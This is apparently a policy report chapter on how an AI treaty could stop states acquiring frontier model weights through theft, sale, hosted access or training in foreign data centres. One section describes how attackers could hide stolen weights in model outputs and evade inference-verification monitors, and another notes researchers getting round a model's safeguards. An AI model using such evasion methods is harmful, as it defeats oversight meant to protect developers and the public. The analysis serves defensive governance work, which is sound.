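Quick detection does not get the files back, either. US prosecutors accuse three Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets about phone processors, including Google's, L'Orient Today reports. Google's systems detected one engineer's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. According to the prosecutors, a device linked to her opened the files in Iran that December.

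### Catching the files on their way out

Weights are large, and this gives the holder its best chance of noticing a theft over the network. Rounded to one byte per weight, the invented trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a decent home connection, sending it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 8 \times 10^{4} \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ hours},$$

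and at 1 megabit a second it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}.$$

At the faster speed, the transfer takes most of a day, which leaves time to respond to an alarm on unusual outgoing traffic if somebody is on duty. The slower transfer is harder to detect because it adds only about 11 gigabytes a day to the traffic of a data centre that may send and receive hundreds. It takes three months, but the model is probably still worth having by then.

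Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, also consider an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes about 13 minutes at 1 megabit a second. A limit on each server is therefore not enough, and the holder has to limit and monitor the total data leaving all servers.

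To stretch the transfer to a year, the holder must limit all data leaving the building to about 250 kilobits a second. At four bytes of text per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens a second, or just under 700 million a day. A developer could accept such a cap on a model that only its own staff use. A popular public service needs far more, so an attacker who has taken over its servers can try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers the service sends to customers.

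Rinberg and colleagues propose a check for this case. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one partly at random. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the request and should get nearly the same answer. The developer does this on a separate, trusted server and compares the two answers. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If a server is hiding data in its choice of tokens, its answers will differ too often, or in places where rounding is an unlikely explanation.

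The team tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the information an attacker could get out unnoticed to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A holder has to run such a check on millions of answers, so even a low false alarm rate would produce false alarms every day. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by adding up weak evidence across many responses, with a rule that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and serving software stay similar to those the operator used to set the rule. They tested four open models on simulated streams of 250 responses. When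 the attacker did not know the seed, the alarm went off after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. It never went off on innocent traffic. Judging by the length of ordinary responses in the experiment, the attacker would have got out less than a kilobyte before the alarm.

They also set the 2025 detector to raise an alarm on a single token in its most suspicious class. It never detected this attacker and raised false alarms on every innocent stream. The comparison is a little harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had left the operator to decide how to combine the evidence.

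An attacker who does know the seed can do better, by altering only those choices that were nearly ties and that rounding might have changed anyway. On one of the four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never caught this attacker within 250 responses, even at about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate the one-terabyte model needs

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{0.03} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}.$$

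A service producing ten billion tokens a day would take more than 70 years to leak the weights, but one producing a trillion a day would take about nine months. Both figures assume that the attacker controls all the servers and stays hidden throughout, and a test of 250 responses cannot show that an attacker would go undetected that long. The paper concludes that verification can limit leaks through this channel but cannot eliminate them. A holder with a very busy service needs to protect the seed nearly as carefully as the weights.

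### Insiders, marked copies and intelligence

To catch an employee who walks out with the weights on a drive, which traffic alarms would miss, the holder needs a record of who opened the weights, when, and what they did with them. RAND asks for such logs from SL2 upward. At SL3 it adds decoys, which here could be files that look like weights and that no honest employee has a reason to open. At SL4 it asks for hardware that protects the logs, since a capable intruder will try to edit them.

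A holder can also mark its copies by slightly changing a few of the weights, in a different pattern for each customer or data centre, so that a leaked copy shows where it came from. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark of some kind. Marks help only once somebody has found the leaked copy, and a thief may blur them by rounding the weights or training the model further. They are most useful against leaks like those at Meta and Mistral, where many people have lawful copies and any of them might pass one on.

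Some thefts will be discovered only by spying on the thief. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Governments thus sometimes know of an intrusion but don't disclose it, often to protect the source. An AI agreement would need a way for governments to give inspectors such evidence in confidence, because otherwise the evidence would seldom reach anyone who could act on it.

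### Who should report, and whether the text must name theft

If "otherwise acquire" is read as a catch-all, it already covers a completed theft. The drafter should still mention theft, because the NPT's negotiating record contains little about the phrase and because theft will arise far more often under an AI agreement than it has under the NPT. It is enough to say that a forgoing state must not acquire or attempt to acquire a model by any means, "with or without the consent of its holder". The agreement also needs a separate verb, "retain", to cover keeping a leaked or stolen copy, together with the duty to report and delete it.

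The developer must report first, since it has the logs. It should tell its own government within days of finding good evidence that weights have left its control, and the government should tell the agreement's inspectors. The report should include enough technical detail to recognise the files elsewhere, and the developer should preserve its logs for the inspectors. Data-centre operators who run models for others should have the same duty. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, is a precedent. If nuclear material is stolen or otherwise unlawfully taken, it requires a party to inform, as soon as possible, other states that appear to be concerned.

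Developers will be tempted to stay silent about a theft, because it embarrasses them and may alarm investors. Penalties should therefore apply only to companies that report late or fail to meet the security standard. Inspectors will also need to see the logs before they treat a report as proof, since a holder state could invent a theft to discredit a rival.

The treaty that bans transfers should also require holders to guard their weights. Article I of the NPT has no express duty of care, and the same omission for model weights would make the ban on transfers easy to evade. A holder state could leave a server poorly protected, let an ally take the weights, and report a theft. If the treaty requires SL4 or better and inspectors check it, the holder state would at least be in breach for the poorly protected server, even if nobody can prove that it meant the ally to take the weights.

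## Purchase, licensing and hosted access

A state that buys a frontier model needs a willing seller, so at least two parties know about the deal and have records of it, which makes a purchase easier to detect than a theft. But deciding which deals a ban should cover is harder, because a developer can let a state use a model without giving up control of it.

| Arrangement | Who has custody of the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who decides its use |
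|---|---|---|---|
| Sold copy | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Copy given as aid | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient, whatever it promised the donor |
| Purchase of the developer | The developer, usually still in the holder state | The new owner, or the holder state's government | The new owner |
| Sealed copy on the buyer's soil | The buyer has the machine and the developer has the keys | Either of them | The buyer, within limits the developer built in |
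| Hosted access | Provider | Provider, or its government | The customer, unless the provider refuses a request |

### Sales, gifts and takeovers

Once a seller hands over readable weights, the buyer can run, alter and copy them without asking anyone. The parties may call their contract a licence and agree that the buyer will delete the files after a year, but the seller cannot enforce deletion on machines it does not control. A treaty should therefore treat any licence that comes with readable weights as a sale.

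A gift has the same result but leaves no payment to trace. The donor is also likely to be a government, which may itself run the office that licenses exports. In the 1950s the Soviet Union promised to help China get nuclear weapons, but according to Selezneva the two governments fell out before anything tangible changed hands. It is unclear whether the United States would now allow its developers' models to go to an ally. The US government vets frontier models under an unpublished framework, and one open question in Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), is whether that framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

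A state could also buy the company that owns the model. The weights need not move, since the new owner can appoint managers who run the model as it asks or later send it a copy. A ban that covers only the transfer of files would not cover such a purchase, so the text has to mention control through ownership. The test should be whether an investor or lender can direct the model's use or obtain a copy, rather than how many shares it holds. A fund with a tenth of the shares and no say in management has acquired very little control. A lender may end up with the weights if its loan entitles it to claim them when the developer goes bankrupt.

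### NATO's dispute over control

The NPT's negotiators argued for years about weapons that one state owns and another helps to operate. The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in allied European countries in 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans doubted that the Americans would risk a strike on the United States to defend them, and several governments considered their own nuclear programmes.

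In December 1960 Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, proposed a multilateral force that would give NATO five American submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The US president would still have had sole authority to fire them, because coded switches called Permissive Action Links would have blocked any other use. Selezneva explains that the force was partly meant to prevent proliferation, since allies with a share in it would have less reason to build their own weapons. Some allies preferred land-based missiles under a dual-key arrangement like the one Britain had negotiated, in which the Royal Air Force could turn on the missile but only the US Air Force could arm the warhead.

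The Soviet Union objected above all to West German servicemen joining the crews, because they would have had access to the missiles no matter who held the codes. The delegations were far apart, according to Hood. Britain's delegate said that proliferation happened only when a state could fire nuclear weapons "without the explicit and concurrent decision of a nuclear weapon state". Soviet drafts allowed a nuclear power to station weapons abroad under its own command, but not to share control of them with its allies. Poland wanted to ban even a physical transfer that left ownership and control unchanged.

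The United States gave up the multilateral force but kept its other arrangements, under treaty wording that its negotiators had deliberately made ambiguous. In April 1967 they told the Soviets that stationing weapons with allies was not a transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer apply. The Soviet government neither endorsed this reading nor publicly contradicted it. The United States published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed.

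Governments still disagree about whether stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory counts as transferring them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States stations nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and trains allied crews to use them. NATO governments maintain that there is no transfer while the United States keeps control of the bombs. Russia has claimed since 2014 that these arrangements breach Articles I and II of the treaty, yet in 2023 it moved nuclear weapons to Belarus. President Putin defended the move by saying that the United States had done the same for decades.

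American bombs in Europe pass Eric Stein's test in peacetime because the United States keeps both custody and the final decision to fire. The multilateral force would have kept the final decision in Washington but let mixed crews share custody. Handing the bombs to allied pilots in wartime fails at least the custody part of the test. Hood concludes that the NPT's text cannot settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful, but that it prohibits the wartime handover because no provision suspends the treaty when war begins.

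An AI treaty should expressly apply in wartime, when a holder state will most want to equip its allies. It should also specify which shared arrangements it allows. Ambiguity helped get the NPT signed, but it also caused a dispute that has lasted more than half a century, and Russia has now used the American reading to justify a deployment of its own. Drafters may be tempted to leave an AI treaty ambiguous too, since holder states will want to protect their companies' foreign business much as the United States protected its bases.

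### A sealed copy on the buyer's soil

A developer can install a model in the buyer's country without handing over readable weights. It ships servers that store the weights encrypted, and the chips decrypt them only inside protected memory. The buyer sends requests and gets answers. The trillion-weight model from earlier needs about 30 H100s, or four ordinary servers, so the installation fits in a cabinet or two.

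The developer must be able to shut down the servers without the buyer's cooperation. A remote shutdown command is not enough, because the buyer can block it by unplugging the network cable. It is safer for the servers to stop automatically unless the developer regularly renews their permission to run. This resembles a Permissive Action Link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, except that the lock controls a single use, while each renewal allows any number of requests until the next renewal is due.

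The choice of renewal period therefore determines how much a state gains by seizing the machine. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use. If a chip serving requests manages $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 30 chips produce

$$\frac{30 \times 10^{14}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 1.5 \times 10^{4} \text{ tokens per second},$$

or about 1.3 billion a day. With monthly renewal, the state could get nearly 40 billion tokens out of the machine before it stopped. Daily renewal limits the loss to 1.3 billion, though a network fault lasting more than a day would then cut off a buyer who has done nothing wrong.

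These figures apply only if the seal holds. A state that has the servers in its own laboratory can open them and probe the chips for as long as it likes. Stein's test forbids access that would let somebody else take the weapons away, and a server cabinet in a defence ministry's basement gives the ministry that kind of access to the model. A sealed model therefore needs a guard comparable to the American soldiers who guard American bombs in Europe. The developer's staff could run it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, on hardware that erases the keys when somebody opens the case.

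Without such a guard, a sealed copy should count as an acquisition, because a buyer holding encrypted files on its own premises is in much the same position as a thief who has taken them without the key. Compared with hosted access, a sealed copy mainly gives the buyer secrecy about what it asks and some protection against being cut off. Both count against allowing it, because they make a breach harder to detect and stop. Some customers have better reasons for wanting a copy on site, such as a law that keeps medical records in the country, but a local data centre run by the provider would satisfy most of them.

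### Whether hosted access is acquisition

Under Stein's test a customer with hosted access has acquired nothing, since neither custody nor the final decision has passed.

That result is right for warheads but unsatisfactory for models. An American bomb at a German air base may deter an attack, but Germany cannot use it from day to day. A ministry that subscribes to a frontier model can use it to write software, translate intercepted messages and plan logistics. The ministry gets nearly all the benefit of having the model, but the test does not count that benefit. A customer buying 1.3 billion tokens a day gets as much work out of the trillion-weight model as a thief running one stolen copy on 30 chips.

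The final decision also means less for hosted access than it does for a bomb. Hosted access is a little like a dual-key system, since the customer chooses the request and the provider chooses whether to answer. But the provider's software approves requests automatically, millions of times a day, which is very different from the "explicit and concurrent decision" that the British delegate had in mind.

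Unlike an owner, a subscriber cannot copy the weights, train away the model's refusals, or be sure that nobody is reading its requests. It may also lose access without warning. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer in the world. A state planning to depend on a model in a war would care a great deal about this risk.

Treating all hosted access as acquisition would ban hospitals from using hosted models and remove a reason for states to join. The multilateral force was an attempt to give allies enough of a share in nuclear weapons that they would not want their own, and hosted access could do the same for states that forgo their own frontier models. This will work only if access is dependable, because a state whose hospitals lose their software overnight has a new reason to want its own copy. Holder states should therefore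 have to give notice before cutting off civilian users, except in an emergency.

A workable treaty would allow ordinary hosted access and define when it becomes control. Access becomes control when the provider gives up its right to refuse requests or close the account, or lets the customer change the weights beyond limits inspectors have approved. Servers reserved for one government, with logs the provider cannot read, should count too. For access that falls short of control, a separate rule could require permission for military and intelligence use and a report on any customer that buys more than about a billion tokens a day. Providers would also have to watch for customers who collect a model's answers to train a rival model.

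### What export law controls

Export control is the main existing tool for stopping such sales. Sellers need a licence to send abroad any goods, software or technology the government has listed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department applied this to AI in its AI Diffusion Rule. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes the rule as a global licensing regime for closed models and the advanced chips used to train and run them. The rule controlled the models' weights, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, so it did not cover foreigners who only used a hosted model. In May 2025, under a new president, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

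The department went much further on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreign customers anywhere in the world and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The government reportedly acted after hearing that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

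Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after agreeing to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. A treaty that binds every holder state would remove much of that difficulty.

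The legal basis was shaky. The department treated remote access to a model as an export, though it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, think the export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" but fit hosted models badly. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein describes great power over frontier models with no coherent standard for using it.

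American export controls no longer have a standing entry for model weights. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the January 2025 rule, including the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The new rule covers chips, including those that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department can still try to control a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June.

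Informal pressure adds to this power. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes how that pressure grew. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, and the letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in July. Conner concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a severe critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports the conclusion. The secrecy of such a system is a problem for a treaty, because inspectors from another state cannot check whether a company follows rules they have never seen.

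China is moving towards published rules. *Announcement No. 48* (2026), from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), proposes adding 23 AI technologies, some related to large models, to the list of restricted exports. Since 16 October, exporters of these technologies have had to register a deal before completing it. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and any change, such as a takeover, that puts a foreign party in control of the technology's owner. Technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release, is exempt.

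EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft also leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models. So in the same year, the United States treated hosted access as an export and China proposed to exempt at least part of it. A treaty between them would need its own definition of a transfer rather than a reference to each party's export law.

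### Putting the duty on sellers

Frontier models have many possible buyers but few sellers. Conner names eight developers as examples, six American and two Chinese. Inspectors could keep an office at every such company, but they could never search every ministry in every forgoing state. Sellers also have money, staff and a licence to lose, so they have reason to obey a rule even when the buyer has none.

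A seller should need a licence for every sealed installation and every large hosting contract, and should send the inspectors a copy. No licence should be available for readable weights. The declaration could use the fields in China's registration form, which include the recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected price. The declaration should also name the buyer's ultimate owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, already requires chip exporters and data centres to check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned from countries of concern. Model developers could run similar checks.

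The buyer's government should file a matching declaration so that inspectors can compare the two, as nuclear inspectors compare shippers' and receivers' reports of nuclear material. The comparison is weaker for models, because selling a copy does not reduce the seller's stock. Payment records can help, because a frontier model is worth a great deal and its price has to appear somewhere in the seller's accounts, perhaps disguised as a consulting contract or an investment on unusually generous terms. Share registers and loan agreements would show who is gaining control of a developer.

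End-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether it is using the product as promised, are of little use when the buyer can read the weights. The official can confirm that the licensed copy is where it should be but cannot rule out a second one. The checks are much more useful for a sealed installation, because the official can compare the serial numbers and seals with the declaration and look for signs that somebody has opened the case. The developer's renewal records should account for every day the servers ran. If a machine's renewal requests stop, the developer should report it within hours, since the buyer may have disconnected the machine to attack the seal.

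Hosted access is harder to check, because a ministry can split its use among front companies or buy through a reseller. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a provider cannot sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so providers would have to set up identity checks on large accounts beforehand. Payment records could link accounts that seem unrelated. Small accounts would escape these checks, but they provide little use of the model.

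All of this depends on at least one party being honest. A developer close to bankruptcy might sell a copy secretly, or trade one for chips or cheap electricity so that no money changes hands. More likely, a holder government will want an ally to have the model and tell its own developer to help. The government can issue a false licence or stage a theft, and its national regulator will not object. International inspectors therefore need direct access to the sellers' records. Some inspectors should come from rival holder states, which have the strongest motive to look for secret transfers. Employees who know of a secret sale should be able to report it to the inspectors without going through their own government.

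## Training a model in another country's data centres

A forgoing state that cannot buy a frontier model may still be able to train one on rented chips. A developer in that state can rent chips in a foreign data centre, upload its data and training program, and direct the run from its own offices. It can then download the weights and run the model at home on a few dozen chips, or leave the weights abroad and use the model remotely. Because the large cluster is abroad, inspectors who visit only the forgoing state's own data centres will not find the training run.

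Chinese AI companies already train models abroad because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. Their experience is the best available evidence of how training abroad works.

### Four things that can be in different countries

When a developer trains a model at home for domestic customers, the developer, chips, weights and users are all in one country, but offshore training spreads them across more than one.

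| Case | Developer from | Chips in | Weights end up in | Users in | Has the forgoing state acquired a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train abroad, run at home | Forgoing state | Host state | Forgoing state | Forgoing state | Yes, it holds a copy |
| Train and run abroad | Forgoing state | Host state | Host state | Forgoing state | Yes, if its developer controls the copy |
| Developer moves its headquarters | Third state, with owners in the forgoing state | Host state | Third state | Anywhere | Only if the owners can direct the model's use or get a copy |
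| Forgoing state as host | Holder state | Forgoing state | Holder state | Anywhere | No, unless it keeps a copy |

The answers assume that the treaty makes a state responsible for its companies. To an outside observer, a model trained and run abroad looks much like hosted access, since requests leave the country and responses come back. But the developer, unlike a subscriber, controls the copy of the model.

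The last case shows why the location of the chips alone cannot determine whether a state has acquired a model. If Malaysia were a forgoing state and an American company trained a model there, Malaysia would gain some rent and tax revenue but no model. It could still seize the servers, so the treaty should allow such training only in a declared facility where the foreign developer keeps control and inspectors are present.

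### Two treaty precedents

The first Soviet draft of the NPT, which Shaker dates to 24 September 1965, expressly extended the ban on manufacture to weapons made "in the territory of other States". The final text dropped these words. That probably changed little, because Article II does not limit its ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons to a state's own territory.

The maker of an AI model is usually a company. If it trains a frontier model abroad, its home government and the host government can each say that they manufactured nothing. Restoring the Soviet phrase would make clear that the ban applies everywhere, but the treaty would still have to specify whose conduct counts.

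According to the U.S. government analysis, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company it partly owns in another party's territory. The older Biological Weapons Convention applies the words "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves. The chemical negotiators applied them to places instead, because international law is clearer about which places a state controls.

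The resulting formula requires a party to destroy any chemical weapons it "owns or possesses", wherever they are, and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. Those places include its territory, ships and aircraft registered under its flag, its military bases abroad and land it occupies.

Applied to AI, the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula would clearly make the host state responsible for a forbidden model on servers in its territory. It would also cover the home state if one of its ministries owned the weights. But if a private or partly state-owned company owned them, the home government could argue that it neither owned nor possessed the model and that the servers were on foreign soil. The convention's negotiators could leave that case unresolved because it was unusual for chemical weapons, but it is the normal case for AI. Article VII narrows the gap by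 requiring each party to apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, though this covers only individuals, not companies.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centres in South-East Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Others rent them. People in the industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now do their heavy training abroad and run the finished models in China, where they need fewer chips (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, August 2026). The practice is called 外训内推, roughly "train outside, infer inside".

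The most specific case is an accusation by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who said on 22 July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied the next day. In Caijing's account of the reply, the ministry objected to politicising technology and did not address the chips in Thailand.

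The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) also describes Chinese companies training models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. In November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese companies were trying to rent more chips abroad before Washington tightened its rules. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed sources, but Chinese and foreign reports describe the same general practice.

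### American law on rented chips

For most of this period, the practice was legal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in advisory opinions that export controls did not cover the remote use of software, and it took the same view of computing capacity supplied over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

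A Chinese company would have struggled to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian operator. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials presume that they will refuse the licence if the chips are going to such a company outside China, though they can consider some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case for China itself. Caijing notes that a Chinese company renting chips could still break American law if it hid its identity behind a shell company or was on a US sanctions list.

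In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access to chips as an export. The bill was still before the Senate in August. BIS then issued its November rule, which requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

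Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

The duty also applies if an operator starts serving such a customer after installing the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave operators already serving such customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Yicai Global reports that Nvidia then told its partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments.

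The November rule controls chips sent to a data centre but not the model trained there. In January 2025 BIS had come closer to controlling the model, with guidance that American cloud providers should look for signs of diversion when they train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS issued the guidance alongside the now-rescinded control on closed models' weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A treaty against acquisition needs a rule on the weights, since they are what the state acquires. It also has to cover chips made without American technology, which an American export rule may not reach.

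### What the host can see

Suppose that a developer wants to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in 90 days, or about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds. An H100 can perform at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. The developer needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}500 \text{ H100s}.$$

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so this cluster would cost about $1 billion to buy. The developer would instead rent it for 70 million chip-hours, for $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster needs about 45 megawatts.

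The operator of the data centre cannot overlook such a customer. The electricity company would also notice the load, but might not find it unusual. According to Caijing, contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, and the whole cluster would be about 2% of that. Power records are more useful for checking what the operator declares. Inspectors should visit an operator that declares 5,000 chips but draws 45 megawatts, which is far more than that many chips need.

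The cluster itself is easy to see, but it is hard to find out who is using it. Before renting out many chips, an operator should establish who owns the customer, who will have the passwords and whether the customer is a reseller. A reseller should have to name its own customers. The United States tried something similar in October 2024, when it offered faster chip deliveries to data centres approved in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that operators might have to provide detailed information about their customers, and that the host government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. A treaty could require both for any large data centre.

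Billing records give the chip-hours that each customer has used. Multiplying these by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the computation the customer has used for training, without anyone reading the customer's data. If the total is high, inspectors can check what the chips are computing. Invoices for chip sales are less reliable evidence of where the chips are. Customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, Caijing reports, but more than 99% of the chips billed there went elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need serial numbers and site visits as well.

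The host is unlikely to catch the weights as they leave, because a customer may normally download its own files. A treaty rule requiring the operator to hold the finished weights until inspectors approve their release would not be enough, because training programs save intermediate copies in case of a fault, and a copy from the last week of a 90-day run is nearly as good as the final one. Inspectors therefore have to give their approval before the run starts. If the developer leaves the weights abroad and uses them remotely, the host can still cut off access and seize the files.

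A trained model may contain some evidence of the chips used to train it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces indicate the type of chip but not the country it was in, so they cannot distinguish chips rented in Malaysia from chips smuggled into China.

### Splitting the run among providers

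A developer can make a large run less visible by dividing it. For example, it could train for nine days with each of ten providers in turn, moving the partly trained model between them. For the trillion-weight model from earlier, the saved files might total 14 terabytes, because the training program keeps extra numbers for each weight. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would transfer them in about three hours. No provider sees more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but each still sees 32,500 chips working for one customer.

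Using many providers at once hides the size of the cluster too. Divided among 43 providers, the run needs about 756 chips at each, which is just under the American limit and draws about one megawatt. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates every few seconds, which is too much traffic for ordinary links between data centres. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, at some cost in efficiency. If each site sends two terabytes of updates once an hour, it needs

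$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{3600} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits per second},$$

which a data centre can readily supply. Each provider then sees a medium-sized customer that keeps its chips busy day and night.

The American rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether the term covers the machines of 43 unrelated companies when a customer has connected them through its own software. The companies may not know about one another, and the supplier's duty to get a licence depends on knowledge.

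Inspectors therefore have to add up the reports from all providers, combining the totals for accounts with the same owner. Each provider should report any customer whose total use passes a threshold. That threshold determines how many providers a developer would have to split the $10^{26}$ FLOP run across to avoid being reported by any of them.

| Reporting threshold per customer | Equivalent H100 chip-hours | Providers needed to stay below it |
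|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 7 million | More than 10 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 700,000 | More than 100 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 70,000 | More than 1,000 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 7,000 | More than 10,000 |

A threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP looks reasonable for this run. That is about a hundred chips running for a month, so most small customers would avoid the paperwork, and a developer trying to split the run to stay under the threshold would struggle to find a thousand willing providers.

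If the treaty's limit were $10^{24}$ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, a reporting threshold a thousand times lower would be only 700 chip-hours, or one chip running for a month. Providers would have to report almost every customer. The American limit would not help either, since 756 H100s at a single provider would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 39 days. Scher and colleagues would instead require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, which is more intrusive but makes it much harder for a developer to split a run.

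Adding up reports works only if inspectors can tell which accounts belong together, and a determined developer would rent through front companies. But the accounts' chips would still start and stop at about the same time, and the accounts would exchange similar amounts of data on a regular schedule. Providers should keep traffic records long enough for inspectors to look for these patterns even months after a run ends.

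### Whether host or home state should bear the duty

When a company trains a model in another country's data centres, both the host state and the company's home state should bear responsibility. The host can see the chips and switch them off, while the home state gets the model and has authority over the company's managers.

If the duty fell only on the host state, developers would look for the least careful host. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that South-East Asia has attracted billions of dollars in pledged investment from American and Chinese companies, partly because its governments profess to be neutral between the two powers. Such governments have little reason to turn away a good customer unless a treaty obliges them to. If the duty fell only on the developer's home state, the treaty would rely on reports from the government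 that stands to gain from the training run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a precedent for sharing the duty in its rules on weapons that one state party abandoned on another's territory. Each state is fully obliged to destroy the weapons, even if the other does nothing. The state that abandoned them must provide the money and technical help, while the territorial state only has to cooperate.

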